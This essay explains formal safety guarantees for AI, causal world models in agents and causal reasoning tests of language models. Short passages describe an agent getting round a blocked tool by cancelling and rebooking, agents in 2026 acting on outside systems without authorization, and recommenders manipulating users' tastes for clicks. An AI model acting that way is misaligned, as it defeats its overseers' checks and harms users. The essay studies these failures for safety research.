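A logical rule can translate a policy faithfully and still be too narrow. For example, if an airline forbids changes to its cheapest bookings and an engineer blocks the tool that changes them, an agent can get the same result without breaking the rule by cancelling a booking and making a new one.

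In 2026, AI agents from several companies acted on outside systems without authorization. A rule writer could hardly have listed each of these actions in advance. A rule permitting contact only with named systems would have worked, if every connection passed through the rule checker.

### Guaranteed Safe AI

*Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (2024), by David Dalrymple and colleagues, extends this approach to much more capable systems. The proposal has three parts. A world model describes how the AI system's actions affect its surroundings, a safety specification states which outcomes are acceptable, and a verifier produces a quantitative guarantee that the system meets the specification in that model. One possible guarantee has the form

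P_M(the system violates φ) ≤ ε for every M in 𝓜,

where φ is the specification, 𝓜 is a set of world models and ε is the highest acceptable risk. The water-tank shield is a small example with one model and ε = 0.

Such a proof covers only the model and the rule as written. If a pipe bursts and the tank loses 2 litres per second, the shield still lets the agent close the valve at 4 litres, and the tank is empty two seconds later. The proof is still correct, but it assumes a loss of at most 1 litre per second. Rules can also be incomplete. In Wang and colleagues' tests, the rule on pouring checks whether the target is on a list of things that may get wet, such as houseplants, so it allows a robot to pour a kettle of boiling water over a houseplant.

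Dalrymple and colleagues reply that a world model need not be complete, but it must include every effect relevant to the specification and, where possible, allow for more than will really happen. An engineer could include burst pipes in the model of the tank. But if the model permits an outflow of 2 litres per second at all times, no shield exists, because an open valve may supply only 1 litre per second and the tank could run dry whatever the agent does. The engineer would have to limit how long a leak can last or accept a small probability of failure, and both require knowledge about pipes that logic does not provide.

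This reply is convincing for a tank, where an engineer can list the relevant effects. It is much weaker for a specification such as "do not harm people", because almost anything might be relevant to it. The review *Towards Safe World Models* (2026) concludes that a model's predictive accuracy alone does not show that it is safe to use. Errors in observation, memory, planning or the execution of an action can also lead to unsafe decisions.

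Proponents can fairly answer that every safety method relies on assumptions, and that a formal model at least lets other people check them. A monitor can also compare the world with the model while the system runs. In Alshiekh and colleagues' design, any observation that the model rules out proves the model wrong. An outflow of 2 litres per second would do so, and could trigger an alarm, though perhaps too late to save the tank.

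Yoshua Bengio, who co-wrote the 2024 proposal, wants a system to learn the model and express its own uncertainty. In 2025 he launched LawZero, a non-profit organisation, to develop what he calls Scientist AI. The system is supposed to have no goals of its own. It would form competing theories that explain the data, and estimate how likely statements are in light of them. Developers could use it as a guard that blocks another agent's action a when the estimated risk is too high:

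P(harm | a, data) = Σ_T P(T | data) · P(harm | a, T),

where T ranges over the theories. Suppose the guard gives a 99% probability to a theory in which the tank's pipes are sound and closing the valve is harmless, and 1% to a theory in which a pipe is leaking and closing the valve empties the tank half the time. The risk is 0.01 × 0.5 = 0.005, so a guard with a limit of 0.001 would keep the valve open. Nobody has to write the correct model in advance, but the guard still needs a theory that includes leaks, a sound probability for it and a definition of harm. Its output is also an estimate, which is weaker than a proof.

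The Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA), a British government funder, set up a programme under Dalrymple to pursue the stricter approach. According to Nora Ammann in *Safeguarded AI*, the original plan in early 2024 was to demonstrate that advanced AI could bring real economic benefits in business and in safety-critical fields. ARIA's *Safeguarded AI* reports that the programme has since moved away from its original plan for Technical Area 2, the machine-learning part. More of the effort now goes into tools for mathematical assurance, with cybersecurity as the main application. ARIA attributes the change to the rapid advance of frontier AI. Dalrymple has become a technical adviser, and Ammann is now programme director. A call for proposals remains open, and ARIA expects to fund a small number of projects from it.

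Cybersecurity suits formal proof better than most fields. A program's source code is an exact description of what the program does, so a verifier needs fewer assumptions about it than about a hospital or a road. Success in cybersecurity would therefore be only weak evidence that anyone can build the world models the 2024 proposal requires for physical and social settings.

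## Causal models that networks learn without being given one

The guaranteed safety that Dalrymple and colleagues propose depends on a good world model, which people would have to write or train for that purpose. A capable agent may already contain a world model that nobody deliberately built. Richens and Everitt (2024) prove in *Robust agents learn causal world models* that any agent that makes nearly optimal decisions under a wide enough range of distribution shifts must have learned an approximate causal model of its environment. The result holds for any architecture and training method.

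### What robust decisions reveal

The theorem concerns causal influence diagrams with one decision and one utility. An agent's regret is the expected utility it loses compared with the best possible policy. Richens and Everitt assume that:

- the decision does not change any environment variable that affects the utility, as when a network classifies an image;
- no single policy is best in every possible environment;
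- the agent knows what has shifted, and has low regret however someone fixes or alters any environment variable (even one it cannot observe), or mixes such changes at random;
- whoever reconstructs the causal model knows the utility function and which variables exist.

Under these conditions the theorem holds for almost every environment, and the only exceptions are finely balanced ones.

The proof works by finding where the agent's decision changes. Suppose an agent decides whether to give hospital patients an antibiotic. It gains 1 point for treating a patient who is infected at that moment, loses 1 point for treating one who isn't, and scores 0 for withholding treatment. We want to find out what the agent has learned about catheters and infection, but we can see only its decisions.

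We tell the agent that nobody on the ward has a catheter. If the chance of infection is then p, treatment is worth p − (1 − p) = 2p − 1 points on average. Next we tell it that this describes only a share q of the patients, and that all the others are infected. The agent cannot tell the two kinds of patient apart, so the average value of treatment is

q(2p − 1) + (1 − q) = 1 − 2q(1 − p).

An optimal agent treats everyone when q is below 1/(2(1 − p)) and nobody when q is above it, so if we see it switch at 0.625, p must be 20%. We then repeat the procedure with a catheter in every patient. If the agent now switches at 0.833, p is 40%, and catheters must affect infection. Finally, we leave the catheters as they are. A switch at 0.667 implies that 25% of patients are infected overall, so a quarter of all patients must have catheters. We have now recovered the whole causal model from the agent's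 yes-or-no decisions. In larger diagrams, the proof works backwards from the utility along each chain of causes in the same way.

We can recover only an approximate causal model from an imperfect agent. If it can lose up to 0.04 points, it may switch anywhere between 0.60 and 0.65 in the first test, so our estimate of p could be anywhere from 17% to 23%. Richens and Everitt prove that these errors grow in proportion to the regret when the regret is small. We can also miss weak causal links entirely. If catheters raised infections only from 20% to 22%, this agent's decisions might not reveal any effect.

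The theorem is consistent with Nastl and Hardt's finding that models with all columns did best in new places. Their tables contained a limited number of real shifts, while the theorem requires low regret under every local change to every variable. A network can work well in every hospital where it will ever be used without meeting that condition. The theorem also doesn't imply that ordinary training produces robust agents. If we cannot tell from the data whether storks bring babies or babies attract storks, no training method can guarantee good decisions under both kinds of intervention.

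### Agents that can pursue many goals

Richens, Abel and colleagues (2025), in *General agents contain world models*, ask what an agent must know to achieve many goals in a single environment whose rules stay the same. The environment has a finite number of states, the agent always sees the current one, and it can get from any state to any other. A goal is a sequence of up to n steps, such as reaching a room and then pressing a button, or a choice between such sequences. Suppose that for every goal, the agent's chance of success is at least 1 − δ times the best possible chance. Its choices then determine P, the probability that a given action in one state leads to another, with an error of at most

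√[ 2P(1 − P) / ((n − 1)(1 − δ)) ].

Giving the agent a choice between two incompatible goals reveals these probabilities. For example, suppose a lever opens a door with an unknown probability. Before pulling it 100 times, the agent must choose whether to aim for the door opening at most k times or more than k times. If the true probability is 70%, a competent agent will switch from the second goal to the first as k increases past about 70.

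With P = 0.5 and δ = 0.1, the maximum error is 0.24 for goals of 11 steps and 0.07 for goals of 101 steps, so agents that plan further ahead must have more accurate models. An agent that cares only about the next state needs no model. Richens and colleagues show this by constructing an agent of this kind that chooses perfectly whatever the probabilities are. In a simulated environment with 20 states and 5 actions, they recovered the probabilities with low average error from agents that failed completely at some goals.

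The bound is much less reassuring for rare events. If an action has a 1% chance of breaking a vase, the permitted error at 101 steps is about 1.5 percentage points, so an agent could satisfy the theorem's condition while treating the accident as impossible. Designers who worry about side effects may care most about such accidents.

Pursuing many goals also requires less causal knowledge than coping with shifts. An agent can plan perfectly if it knows how each action changes the state, even if it doesn't know which of two simultaneous features of the state causes the other. It needs to know that only when someone intervenes on one of the features. The proof also assumes that the agent observes everything, but *General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity* (2026) extends the claim to agents without full observation.

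### Reading the model, and what the agent does with it

Richens and Everitt hope that people will extract causal models from capable agents and use them in methods that require them, such as counterfactual fairness. Both theorems come with extraction procedures, but the 2024 procedure needs a list of the relevant variables, the utility function and the agent's decisions under a great many shifts, and the 2025 procedure needs a description of every state. We could interpret the switch points in the antibiotic example because we already had the variables "catheter" and "infection", but nobody has a complete list of such variables for a hospital.

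Richens and colleagues also point out that their theorem proves only that the agent's policy contains the model, not that the agent uses it to plan. Someone who inspects the network may find no part that corresponds to "infection".

An accurate model also does not make an agent harmless. Richens and Everitt prove that the same causal model is enough to find a good policy for any utility that depends on its variables, including the recommender's utility from clicks. A recommender that has an accurate model of how political posts change people's tastes is better able to get clicks by changing those tastes.

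### Do language models know causes or repeat them?

Language models can answer some causal questions although nobody gave them a causal model. Zečević, Willig and colleagues (2023) argued in *Causal Parrots* that these models only recite causal facts from their training text. A model can answer that smoking causes cancer because many people have written so, even if it could never have worked this out from medical data. They conjecture that language models succeed at causal questions when the training text contains correlations between statements of causal facts. Reciting may be good enough for a question that someone has already answered in writing, but it won't help with one that nobody has, such as what a new drug does.

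The Corr2Cause test, also from 2023, removes the familiar facts. Its questions describe correlations between variables with names like A, B and C, and ask what causes what. Suppose A and B are independent, but each correlates with C. If there are no hidden causes, A and B must both cause C, because A and B would correlate if C caused either of them. Zhijing Jin and colleagues, who created the test, found that 17 language models did little better than guessing. Fine-tuning helped, but the gains largely disappeared when the researchers renamed the variables or rephrased the questions.

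Those models are now old, and developers have since trained many models by reinforcement learning on problems with checkable answers, where a program rewards correct answers. In *Correlation or Causation*, Fu, Bao and colleagues (2025) examined how this training affects the way a model reaches its answers. They replaced the model's written reasoning with random steps and, separately, added a misleading hint such as "I think the answer is w". Ideally, the random steps would change the answer and the hint would not.

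GPT-4 often failed this test. Random steps cut its accuracy on three-digit multiplication from 82% to 4%, so it relied on its reasoning for that task. Random steps made almost no difference on nine-digit addition, but the misleading hint cut accuracy from nearly 100% to 83%. Across the tasks, ordinary language models had the ideal pattern in 30% of cases and reasoning models in 63%.

That comparison mixes models of different ages and sizes. Three models built on the same 32-billion-parameter base allow a fairer comparison. The version trained to follow instructions and the version trained by distillation (imitating reasoning written by a stronger model) each had the ideal pattern on three of six tasks. The version trained mainly by reinforcement learning on checkable answers had it on five. However, these counts depend on significance tests. DeepSeek-R1 failed on addition because the hint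 reduced its accuracy by 1.8%, while a 2.2% loss for GPT-4 on a smaller logic dataset counted as no effect.

Fu and colleagues also measured reliance on spurious features more directly. They inserted irrelevant numbers into mathematics problems, such as "given that a = 7 and b = −5" in a question that contains neither a nor b. At first, a 3-billion-parameter model's accuracy was 39% lower on the altered problems than on the originals. After 2,000 steps of reinforcement learning, with no causal graph and no indication of which numbers to ignore, the drop was about 17%.

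This is good evidence that a training signal can reduce one kind of shortcut, although a 17% drop is still large. Fu and colleagues' explanation is less secure. They link the smaller drop to better causal patterns in the model's reasoning, but the correlation of −0.68 comes from a few checkpoints in two training runs and is not significant at the usual threshold (p = 0.065). The patterns also describe whether a model's answer depends on its own reasoning, not whether the model knows what causes what in the world.

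Tests in 2026 still found serious weaknesses in that knowledge. *METER* (2026) tests models with questions from all three rungs of Pearl's ladder about the same passages, and leaves out questions that models can answer without reading the passage. Irrelevant material easily distracted the models when they had to identify causes, and on the higher rungs their answers often departed from the passage. *The Illusion of What If* (2026) also describes a breakdown in counterfactual reasoning. *METER* dates from April 2026, so its findings may not hold for models released since.

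Other new tests are closer to practical work. *CausalDS* (2026) evaluates agents that analyse data, and *ACED-Bench* (2026) evaluates how agents acquire causal evidence and act on it.

### Training a network to match a causal model

A developer who doesn't want to rely on what a network happens to learn can train its internal states to match a chosen causal model. Geiger, Wu and colleagues (2021), in *Inducing Causal Structure for Interpretable Neural Networks*, call their method interchange intervention training. The developer assigns each intermediate variable V in the causal model to a group of neurons. The network then processes two inputs, a base b and a source s, and the neurons for V take the values they had for the source while everything else continues from the base. The same swap in the causal model gives the correct output. Training minimizes

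Σ Loss( causal model's output for b with V from s, network's output for b with V's neurons from s ),

summed over pairs of inputs.

In their smallest example, a network has to output "true" only if both of its inputs are true. One neuron is supposed to represent the first input and another the second, and the network outputs "true" if their values add up to more than 1. The network starts with these values:

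| Inputs | First neuron | Second neuron | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|
| true, true | 0.50 | 0.55 | 1.05 |
| true, false | 0.45 | 0.05 | 0.50 |
| false, true | 0.05 | 0.50 | 0.55 |
| false, false | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The network answers all four inputs correctly. But if we take the first neuron's value from the input "true, false" and the second's from "false, true", the sum is 0.95 and the network outputs "false", although both neurons are supposed to mean "true". Each neuron also carries a little information about the other input, and the network depends on it. Only 26 of the 32 possible swaps (81.25%) give the right result, but all 32 do after one training step on such a swap.

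Geiger and colleagues tested interchange intervention training on three larger tasks. In one, the network receives four handwritten digits in a grid, and the digit in the top left corner determines which of the other three it should output. The others are following commands in a grid world and judging how two sentences are related. On all three, networks trained with this method generalized better to new combinations than networks given extra training examples or networks also trained to predict the intermediate variables. The second comparison is relevant to concept labels, because a network can predict a concept correctly without using it in its decision, and swapping values trains the network to use it.

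If the loss reaches zero, the causal model is guaranteed to be a "causal abstraction" of the network, meaning that matching interventions on the two always have the same effect. This does not guarantee that the causal model is true. *Inducing Causal Structure for Interpretable Neural Networks Applied to Glucose Prediction* (2025) uses the method for patients with type 1 diabetes, where a wrong model of insulin would make the network wrong in the same way. It also notes that results can depend on which neurons the developer assigns to each variable.

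Researchers also use causal abstraction to look for causal models in networks not trained this way. Since a variable may be spread over many neurons, they first apply a mathematical map to the network's activations, then swap parts of the result. *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma* (Sutter, Minder and colleagues, 2025) proves that if this map can be arbitrarily complicated, almost any network matches almost any algorithm. The main condition is that different inputs produce different activations. A sufficiently flexible map can then identify the input from the activations and carry out the algorithm itself.

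Their experiments confirm this. One task is to complete sentences such as "When Mary and John went to the shop, John gave a drink to", where the answer is Mary. Untrained language models with random weights matched an algorithm for this task in 100% of swaps. Requiring the map to be linear avoids the problem, but it assumes that networks store information linearly, and there is evidence that they don't always. Sutter and colleagues see no principled way to decide how complicated a map may be, but they found that simpler maps were enough as training progressed, so the complexity a match requires may still be informative.

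This criticism is much weaker against interchange intervention training, because the developer chooses the neurons before training and cannot adjust the map afterwards to get a match. But it is a serious problem for anyone who hopes to inspect a capable agent's internals and identify the causal model that the theorems imply it has learned.

### The argument from scale

Sutton's argument that general methods overtake built-in knowledge has gained support since 2019. Multi-step logical deduction was long a standard example of what neural networks could not do without symbolic structure. In tests by Fu and colleagues, GPT-4 answered 71% of questions correctly on ProofWriter, a set of deduction problems, and DeepSeek-R1, which has no logic layer, answered 89%. On three-digit multiplication, GPT-4 scored 82% and DeepSeek-R1 scored 99%.

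The evidence from mathematical proof is more mixed. In 2024, Google DeepMind's AlphaProof and AlphaGeometry 2 together solved four of the six problems at the International Mathematical Olympiad. AlphaProof wrote its proofs in Lean, which checked every step, and AlphaGeometry 2 combined a language model with a symbolic engine, so supporters of neurosymbolic systems can fairly count the result as a success. A year later, a version of Google's Gemini solved five of the six problems in ordinary language without a formal prover, so the prover was useful but not necessary at that level.

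These results weaken the claim that networks need built-in symbols to reason well. They are much weaker evidence that networks avoid spurious correlations, because a model can become more accurate and still rely on them. Fu and colleagues trained two copies of a small model on the same mathematics data, one by distillation and one by reinforcement learning. The distilled copy scored higher on the original problems but lower on those with irrelevant numbers, so a developer who looked only at the original problems would have chosen the copy that was easier to mislead.

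The reinforcement learning that helped here also requires a correct answer that a program can check. Unlike mathematics problems, college admissions decisions have no such answer.

Greater capability can make side effects worse. Better prediction would not stop the robot from breaking the vase in its path, and a stronger planner will find more ways to gain from changes that nobody wanted. The agents that acted on outside systems without authorization in 2026 were highly capable.
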